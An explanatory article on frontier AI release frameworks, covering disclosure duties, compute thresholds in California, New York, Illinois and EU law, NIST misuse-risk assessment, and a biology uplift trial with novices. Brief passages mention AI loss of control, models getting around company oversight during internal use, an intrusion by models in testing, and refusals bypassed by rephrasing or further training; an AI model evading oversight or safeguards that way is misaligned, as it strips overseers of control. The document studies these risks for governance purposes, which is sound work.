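# Frameworks for responsible AI release: assessing misuse risk, disclosing it and enforcing the rules

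## What release frameworks are and where they came from

A release framework is the set of procedures and rules that the developer of a powerful AI model uses to decide whether, how and to whom to release it, and to account to others for that decision. Most of these rules cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Developers wrote the first frameworks for themselves, as voluntary policies and promises. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have since turned parts of these frameworks into legal duties, and the European Union regulates the same kind of model under its AI Act.

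### The release decision and who knows what

Releasing a model means making it available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own products. Developers usually choose among several levels of access. They can keep a model for their own staff, open it to a few partners, sell access over the internet while the model stays on company servers, or publish the model itself for anyone to download.

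At that point the developer knows much that nobody else does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the main items: what data went into training, what safety problems arose during development, and how the model performed on internal tests. Outsiders cannot get this information by building a comparable model, because one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. A customer who tries the finished product for a week learns little about what a skilled attacker could do with it.

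The gap matters more because developers don't bear all the harm from a bad decision. When a model helps a fraudster, the victim bears the loss, and a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. The basic case for disclosure is that the developer has the best information but also a reason to interpret it optimistically, while the people exposed to the harm cannot object to a risk they have never heard of.

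*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) made this case to California's governor with two historical parallels. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, which limited consumers' choices and weakened state efforts to protect them. Energy companies documented climate risks internally, and from this Bommasani and colleagues conclude that someone outside a company should check its claims about risk, an approach they call "trust but verify". They do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Their argument requires only that a company has private knowledge and a commercial interest in the outcome.

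Disclosure also suits a field where experts disagree about how large the danger is. Some think AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control over AI systems are decades away, and others think societal-scale harm could come within months. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", because rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late. A duty to publish test results is a comparatively light burden if the worry proves groundless, and it produces some of the missing evidence either way, although it does not by itself prevent any release.

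Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information, including protecting trade secrets and the security of the model. A detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous task could itself help someone attempt it. The White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and California's law of 2025 all let developers withhold sensitive material. This exception is hard to avoid, but it means that the developer makes the first judgement about what is too sensitive to publish. The duty to disclose therefore leaves in place some of the original gap in knowledge that it was meant to close.

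### Misuse, safeguards and the documents

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. It differs from an accident, where a well-meaning user gets a false or harmful answer, and from harm that a model causes on its own. In an everyday case, a scammer clones the voice of someone's relative and phones to ask for money. In a severe case, a person with little scientific training uses a model to help make a biological weapon.

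AI-assisted scams are well documented, although Bengio and colleagues note that nobody has systematic data on how common they are. The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from tests before release. In 2025 several companies added extra protections to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. That is weaker than showing that the models would help, and much of the argument over release rules is about how much a company should do in response to such a finding. The frameworks deal mainly with severe harms, so a company that follows one perfectly may still have a serious fraud problem.

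A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, monitor accounts for suspicious use, limit who gets access, and protect the model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them for download. Outside researchers can then study and adapt the model freely, but the developer cannot recall it, and monitoring on the developer's own servers does not cover the downloaded copies.

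A safety framework is a standing policy that describes, ahead of any particular model, how a company will assess severe risks, which safeguards it will apply and who decides on release. A system card (or model card) accompanies one model and describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. Readers can compare the two to check whether the company did what it said it would, as far as the card is candid.

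### Model cards and GPT-2

The card is the older of the two. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one to two pages. They had in mind commercial face-recognition systems that worked badly for darker-skinned women. This problem came to light only after the systems were in use, when people such as the researcher Joy Buolamwini found that the software did not detect their faces. The proposed card had nine sections, including basic details, intended use, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Its central content was performance figures broken down by group, such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of these. The paper's two worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments.

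These cards addressed unsuitable use more than malicious use. The section on out-of-scope uses was inspired by warning labels on food and toys, and a warning label does not deter a fraudster. Mitchell and colleagues also expected a market incentive to help, since buyers could compare models by their cards. That incentive is much weaker for the risks that today's system cards cover, because victims of misuse are usually not the developer's customers. The form has lasted, and system cards are still public documents that accompany the model.

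Misuse became a reason to delay a release in February 2019, when OpenAI published a small version of its text generator GPT-2 and withheld the full one. Some researchers immediately called this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, MIT Technology Review reported that year. In May OpenAI changed course and adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one after another. It released four sizes over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says the purpose was to leave time between versions to analyse risks and benefits.

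When OpenAI released the second-largest version in August, it wrote that a research partner's findings, or malicious use of that version, could still change its plan to release the largest. It did not say how much misuse would be enough. Later safety frameworks are meant to fill this gap by setting thresholds in advance.

In November OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and explained why. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The largest model scored 6.91, the next one down 6.72 and the one below that 6.07, so releasing the largest added little to what was already public. This is an early case of reasoning from marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda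 for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no instances.

That finding shows less than it might seem. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat and that motivated people could build similar models themselves. The company had also not yet released the largest model, so nine months without visible misuse was evidence about the smaller ones. Without a comparison case, nobody can tell whether the staged release prevented harm or whether GPT-2 was not very useful to criminals. The episode matters more as a precedent for procedure. At its own discretion, OpenAI tested for misuse, took the results into account in the release, and published its reasons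 along with a model card based on the one that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed.

### From promises to statutes

Governments became seriously involved after ChatGPT's release. In July 2023 several leading companies made eight voluntary commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Two of them bear directly on release. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, with particular attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks. They also promised a public report on every significant new model. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to ones more powerful than the industry's current best, which left out GPT-4 and Claude 2. The text contains no penalty and names nobody to check compliance. It calls the commitments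 "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered the same ground.

The next round of commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, established the safety framework as a standard document. Companies agreed to each publish one, focused on severe risks, before the following summit in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists sixteen initial signatories, including Chinese, Korean, Emirati and American firms, and more joined later. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

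California's legislature tried to go much further the same summer with SB 1047. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to shut down models under their control. It would also have let the attorney general hold them liable for harm. The bill would have required annual outside audits, imposed duties starting before training, and created a new state board.

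Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security", while large models would face strict standards even for basic functions. Still, he wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and that consequences for bad actors must be enforceable. He then asked a group of academics for advice, which became the report by Bommasani and colleagues.

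AI models had become more capable by the time the report appeared in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues noted that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and that Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. The researchers did not endorse a particular bill. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California presented it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

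Like SB 1047, SB 53 identifies frontier models by the computation used in training, so the signed law did not fix the defect that the veto message had stressed. But it requires less of developers, whose main duty is now to publish and report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law dropped the shutdown capability, the duties before training, the annual audits and the larger fines. Under SB 1047, a developer could have been fined up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, or $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing to train. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

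New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine such measures and concluded that the most burdensome had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Lawmakers may have settled on what was workable, or they may have required only what companies had already agreed to do. Even in the second case, companies can no longer quietly drop those commitments, because they are now statutory duties.

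The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. A Code of Practice followed in 2025, which developers may sign to show that they meet the Act's requirements. The US federal government has kept to voluntary arrangements, and in a June 2026 order it invited companies to give it access to models before release. That same month, however, it used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, so it still has other ways to compel companies.

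| Instrument | Year | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 2023 | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments | 2024 | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice | 2025 | Voluntary in form, with legal effect: a signatory can use it to show compliance with the Act |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Binding |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Binding |
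| US federal order on access before release | 2026 | Voluntary |

### The parts of a complete framework

A framework needs six parts to hold a developer to account, and each depends on the ones before it. Coverage defines which developers and models fall under the rules. Assessment means finding out what the model could help a malicious person do. The decision, based on that assessment, is whether to release the model, release it with more safeguards or hold it back. Disclosure means telling the public or a regulator what the developer found and chose. Checking means that someone independent tests whether that account is true. A penalty gives the developer a reason to care about the result, but a fine for a false report is of little use if nobody can discover that the report is false.

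OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 had only the middle three of the six parts, and SB 1047 came closest to having all six. The instruments that followed overlap most in the middle of the chain. CSIS compared nine of them and found that all nine included a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. They differ on independent checking. California's legislators added a requirement for an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. New York's legislators dropped a similar duty from the RAISE Act, while Illinois kept one.

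## Which models and developers the rules cover

To decide which developers their laws cover, the EU and the three American states first look at training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the American threshold is 10^26, ten times as many. The American states also apply a test of company size, while the EU lets officials add or exempt individual models.

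### How the laws draw the line

California wrote the definitions that New York and Illinois later adopted almost word for word. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or begun to, so a company can qualify before its model is finished.

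A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small frontier developer therefore counts as large if its corporate group's revenue exceeds that threshold.

Most of the duties depend on whether a frontier developer counts as large. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large ones must also write and follow a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. The main penalty clause of New York's amended RAISE Act, set out in the State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers only large frontier developers, as do California's fines. Smaller frontier developers therefore face no comparable fine for breaching their duties.

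The 10^26 figure predates all of these statutes. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a commentary by the law firm McDermott, traces it to Executive Order 14110, a federal order that required reports on models of that size.

The EU test is formally about capability. The AI Act reserves its heavier duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the provider, the EU's term for the company that puts a model on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance,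 so the deadline can fall before training ends.

A provider may argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, not as grounds for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The rules apply regardless of revenue.

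The EU also uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to help identify general-purpose models of any kind. Providers of these models must mainly supply documentation and have a copyright policy. The rest of the EU discussion here covers the systemic-risk tier.

### A worked example

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are in effect the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter that the computer performs to process each token, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

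A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the EU line and about a third of the American one. With the same training text, only the size of the model changes the result:

| Parameters | Estimated operations | Above the EU line? | Above the American line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
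| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The rule covers the main training run. A developer whose estimate for that run is just under 10^26 operations also has to add the compute it uses for reinforcement learning afterwards, which could put the model over the threshold.

### Hard cases

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one, which transfers much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the text signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The final version leaves them out, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports. A company that distils its own frontier model is still a frontier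 developer in all three states, but it does not have to publish a transparency report for the small model unless that model's own count of training operations exceeds 10^26.

The EU position is less clear. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation as a technique that blurs the line between models. That suggests a company's own distilled versions share the status of the original model. It is not clear that the same applies when a rival trains a small model on the large one's answers. The Commission would probably have to designate the rival's model to cover it.

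**Fine-tuning someone else's model.** Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and trains it a little further. In California and New York, the start-up is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no such wording. It refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the computing power used in the original training run. A court would probably not read this as covering every hobbyist, but the text is looser than the California and New York laws. California's abandoned SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives as 3 × 10^25 operations.

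The Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the original training compute, and anyone whose modification takes more than that becomes the modified model's provider. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, the limit is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the modifier can neither learn nor estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The Commission concedes that few modifications now reach this level.

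That is a weakness where misuse is concerned, because removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than a third of its training. But the fraction is only an indicator, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore still pursue someone who made a model much more dangerous with little computation.

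A developer can improve a model's answers at the time of use by letting it work longer on each question or by running many copies at once. The thresholds don't count this computation because they measure only training. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations stays below the American threshold however much computation a customer uses to run it on a single problem. The Commission has slightly more discretion. When a provider contests its model's classification, the guidelines strongly advise the provider to describe the tools the model will use and how much text it can handle at once, both of which affect what the model can do in practice.

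In the American states, revenue matters only after a developer has crossed the compute threshold. A company with $100 billion in sales that trained nothing larger than the 400-billion-parameter model would have no duties under the three statutes, but in the EU it would face the full set of systemic-risk duties. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators accepted that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and left the problem to "additional legislation".

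The EU rules apply to developers of open-weight models even if their offices are outside the EU. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, and the developer, not the repository, is the provider. The Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation requirements and from appointing a representative in the Union, unless their model is classified as posing systemic risk. A foreign developer can also clearly exclude the EU market, in which case a company that then builds the model into a product for Europeans becomes the provider instead.

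The American laws are less explicit about foreign developers. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, California's statute has no territorial limit, while New York's covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Illinois follows California, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), except that large developers must file a disclosure statement before they operate there. As written, these laws impose the same duties on foreign and American laboratories that publish a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

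If a foreign developer ignores the rules, its duties don't pass to a company in the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), interprets the New York law as excluding companies that only host, license or build on other people's models. An American firm could therefore serve the foreign model to millions of customers without becoming a frontier developer under the law.

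### Deployment and internal use

Under all three American statutes, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or build it into other software. Selling access online and publishing the weights both qualify. California and New York exempt access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model, and Illinois also exempts research. Without such an exception, a developer could not give outside testers a model until it had published the report that their findings should inform. But "primary purpose" is open to interpretation, and a company might describe early access for favoured customers as evaluation.

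The EU's nearest equivalent is "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of commercial activity, whether free or paid. This includes supplying it through online access, downloads or chatbots.

Internal use matters because a model can do harm before its developer releases it, as the July 2026 intrusion by models still in testing showed. Internal use is not deployment under the American definition, since no third party receives the model, and the state laws deal with it separately. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of any assessments of this risk, normally every three months. California lets the developer set another reasonable schedule itself, while New York and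 Illinois require the regulator's agreement.

In the EU, some internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market. The Commission counts internal use when the model runs processes essential to a product or service for others, or when it affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that a company keeps only for its own research seems to fall outside this definition. For a model in the systemic-risk tier, the duty to assess and reduce risk applies throughout its lifecycle, which the Commission says begins when the main training run starts.

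### Compute, revenue or capability

The main argument for using compute as a threshold is that it is easy to administer. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which the developer can estimate before training begins, so a company can learn that it has duties before it has built anything dangerous. The Commission still calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of "scope creep" as cheaper computing brings more developers above a fixed threshold. Better training methods can also give dangerous abilities to models below the threshold, which was part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

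From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions each year and recommend whether to change them. It must consider how early and how easily a developer can tell that it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. Compute is hard for outsiders to verify because a developer can keep the figure private. Only the legislature can change California's definitions, whereas the European Commission can adjust the EU thresholds through secondary legislation.

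Revenue is easier to check from outside, and a revenue test spares small firms the cost of compliance. But a company's revenue does not show how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with almost no sales could use investors' money for a training run above 10^26 operations and would owe no safety framework. New York's earlier text would have covered that laboratory, because it defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. MultiState judges that both versions cover the most advanced developers. That may be true of the established companies, but the revenue test could miss a well-financed newcomer. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company growing very fast could release a frontier model months before it counts as large.

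Capability is the criterion closest to the danger. But someone has to test for it, usually after the expensive part of training is over, and a developer whose legal duties depended on its own test results would have a reason not to test thoroughly. The Commission also judged it infeasible to list precisely the capabilities a model must have to count as general-purpose. The EU's combination of compute and capability seems the better design, because compute gives an early presumption that evidence about capability can correct. It depends, however, on officials noticing a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, whose developer has no automatic duty to tell them about it. The American statutes have no equivalent correction. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements by rule, but the compute threshold is set by statute.

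South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers a much wider group. It applies to businesses that develop AI or use it to offer products or services, including foreign ones whose activities affect the Korean market or users. Many of its duties depend on what the AI is for, with extra requirements for "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care, energy and hiring. A firm that sells hiring software built on another company's model can therefore have duties in South Korea even though it would not be a frontier developer in California. The Act's safety duties also have a compute threshold, which the implementing decree sets at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American states.

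## How misuse risk is assessed before release

The American state laws require large developers to assess catastrophic risk but mostly let them choose the method. The most explicit public procedure for assessing misuse risk is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or AI 800-1, from NIST, the US government's standards agency. The guidance is voluntary, and the current version is a second draft from January 2025. It may still carry some legal weight, because California requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards into their safety frameworks.

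A "dual-use foundation model" is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks that threaten public safety, or that someone could easily modify to do so. NIST applies the term even to a model whose safeguards block those tasks. The assessment of misuse risk starts before training, when the developer chooses which harms to consider and describes who might cause them. The developer later tests what the model can do and whether the safeguards hold, then estimates the remaining risk.

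### Choosing the harms

Before a model exists, its developer has to forecast what it will be able to do. NIST recommends starting from "proxy models", models already in use that probably have similar abilities. The developer looks at how often people misuse them, how useful they are for dangerous work, and how well their safeguards have held up. If a weaker model already poses a particular risk, testing the new model for that risk becomes a priority. If the forecast is uncertain, NIST suggests testing more often during training.

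Most company frameworks cover the same few dangers: biological and chemical weapons (often together with radiological and nuclear ones), cyberattacks, and loss of control, which means an AI system operating outside anyone's control. Companies assess loss of control in the same process as misuse, although it isn't strictly misuse because nobody intends it. The EU Code of Practice adds harmful manipulation, the large-scale distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion or deception. The US government's testing centre, which succeeded the institute that wrote AI 800-1, has a narrower focus. Its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" it tests for.

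This list leaves out most of the harm AI is already known to do. Companies applying their safety frameworks rarely base release decisions on fraud, discrimination, fake sexual images of real people, job losses or damage to users' mental health. NIST's AI 800-1 is somewhat broader and includes sexual images of children and non-consensual sexual images of adults alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

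There are decent reasons to assess only a short list of risks before release. Nobody can undo a pandemic, but courts can compensate fraud victims and developers can correct a biased product after release. Laws already prohibit fraud and discrimination. Some societal harms also can't be tested for in advance. Whether a model will put people out of work, for example, depends on how thousands of employers use it.

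That last reason doesn't explain every omission, since a developer can easily check before release whether a model will produce fake sexual images. Small harms can also add up to more damage than a catastrophe. California's law counts damage above $1 billion as catastrophic only if it comes from a single incident, so $5 billion stolen from a million people in separate scams would not qualify. And because developers largely choose the list themselves, they can leave out harms that would be awkward for their business. A short list is a defensible basis for deciding whether to hold a model back, but a model that passes may still do a lot of damage.

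### Describing who would do what

For each harm, NIST asks the developer to write a threat profile that identifies who might misuse the model, what tasks they would need to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and how this would lead to harm. One ability can require several profiles because it can help attackers with different skills, budgets and aims. For example, a model that finds flaws in software might help a criminal gang extort money from a hospital, or help a foreign government spy on it.

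For biological and chemical weapons, NIST treats states separately and suggests three profiles for other actors: an organised violent group with some money, a single person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The developer then considers each actor's laboratory experience, available time, access to materials and skill at using AI models. Skill matters because a person who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may get little from a model that would be very useful to an expert.

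The profile also shows how much of the harm depends on the model. Most serious attacks require a series of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. An attacker who gets excellent written advice may still fail to obtain materials or carry out the physical work. NIST notes that existing controls on dangerous materials may affect the real-world risk more than the model does.

Developers are poorly placed to write these profiles alone, because governments hold most of the information about who is trying to build weapons and how far they have got, and much of it is secret. NIST therefore suggests that government agencies supply developers with suitable profiles. Without that help, a company has to guess at parts of the attacker's profile, and every later test depends on that profile.

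### Testing what the model can do

Automated tests are the cheapest kind of evidence. A developer gives the model a set of questions or a computer task, and software grades the result. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a recent test that the company Scale developed with the US testing centre to help government agencies judge the risk models pose in chemistry.

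NIST recommends using quick tests mainly to rule out danger. If a model fails at something much easier than the harmful task, it probably can't help much with the harmful task either. If it passes, or the result is unclear, the developer should use slower, more precise tests. This approach was sensible when models were weak, but by 2025 OpenAI's o3 was already outscoring most expert virologists on a test. Developers can't use a test to rule out danger if every new model passes it.

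A model's failure on a misuse test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed. NIST advises testers to vary the prompts, give the model software tools and train it further on the task. If a real attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for that when interpreting the score. Testers must also check that the questions were not in the model's training data, since a model that has memorised the answers will look more capable than it is.

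The methods are still immature. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's 2026 announcement of a draft guide, says that consistent practices for making such tests valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". Elsewhere, NIST writes that many AI evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured, let alone of whether the measurement was valid. A developer can therefore report an exact score without anyone knowing what it implies about a real attack.

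Expert red-teaming is closer than multiple-choice testing to the way people use a model. A specialist in biosecurity, for example, might pose as an attacker in a long conversation and then judge how useful the answers would be. The specialist can follow up on vague replies and notice subtle mistakes that a multiple-choice test would miss. But because specialists already know what to ask, red-teaming is a good test of what the model knows and a poor test of what a novice could do with it. The results also depend on the judgement of a few people, whose reasoning may be too sensitive to publish.

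To measure a model's uplift, or how much more capable it makes people, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who don't. The best studies are controlled trials that randomly assign who gets the model, so that differences in skill or motivation should roughly balance out. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills.

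Trials take time and are hard to run well. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined the methodological problems of these trials in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. They interviewed 16 practitioners and found problems at every stage, according to their summary of the research, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026). Emerging solutions include shared libraries of tasks, which would let researchers compare one trial with another.

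NIST has also started to write guidance on assessing misuse risk. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for super intelligence) announced a draft on 24 November and invited comments until 22 February 2027. The guidance's future is uncertain. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the US testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

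### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

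Participants came to the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance so they couldn't switch to a more favorable one later.

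That measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would probably have detected a huge effect but could easily have missed a moderate one.

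The more detailed results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group had got that far. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

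Records of participants' activity suggest why the help was limited. Models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices were unlikely to notice. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model, perhaps because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of it. NIST had warned that inexpensive tests can suggest dangers that more realistic tests don't confirm. In this study, models that did very well on written biology tests helped beginners only a little.

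The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could push the result in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, and the researchers simplified some tasks and kept them separate. But the sessions totalled at most 156 hours and participants weren't allowed to study at home, while a determined attacker could keep going for years. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. The forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the blinding and advance registration make it harder for a funder to influence the outcome.

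The trial's range still includes a 2.6-fold improvement, which would be alarming if it applied to a real weapon. The trial therefore doesn't show that companies were wrong to add protections against this danger in 2025.

Models have changed a great deal since the trial, which began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The newest model participants used came out in August 2025. By December 2026 the same companies had reached Claude 5, Gemini 4 and GPT-6, and their models could work through long computer tasks by themselves. Some of the obstacles that held participants back, such as working out the right DNA sequence, are computer tasks, and Hong and colleagues noted that specialised biology systems had already reduced such errors. Lack of manual skill may be a more lasting obstacle. The trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models used by beginners, but it can't show that a model released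 today is safe.

### Testing the safeguards

A capable model is less dangerous if attackers can't use its dangerous abilities, so the developer also has to test the safeguards. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers removing dangerous material from training data, refusal training, monitoring and limits on access. GovAI also counts testing before release as a safeguard, because the results help developers design the others.

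In a red-team exercise, testers try to defeat a model's safeguards. NIST recommends giving them a definite goal, such as getting the model to complete a harmless task that the safeguards should treat as forbidden. Testers should have at least as much information as an attacker would, and an incentive to succeed. Employees who hope the product will launch on time are a poor choice, which is one argument for using outside testers. NIST also suggests testing the model with and without its safeguards to see how much they contribute.

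NIST points out that a model trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply if the user rephrases it or adds some text. Monitoring may still catch the user, unless the model has open weights. For open-weight models, the relevant test is whether someone with a copy could remove the refusals by training it further.

Even a thorough red-team exercise measures only the effort an attack requires, while the risk depends on how many attackers would make that effort. If a red team needs 30 hours to get past a safeguard, for example, that is enough to deter a bored teenager but perhaps not a terrorist group.

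### Marginal risk

The last step is to estimate how much risk a release would add. NIST asks developers to compare a model with the tools that attackers already have, including other AI models. As with GPT-2, the assessment concerns marginal risk. A model that gives dangerous advice may add little risk if the same advice is easy to find online.

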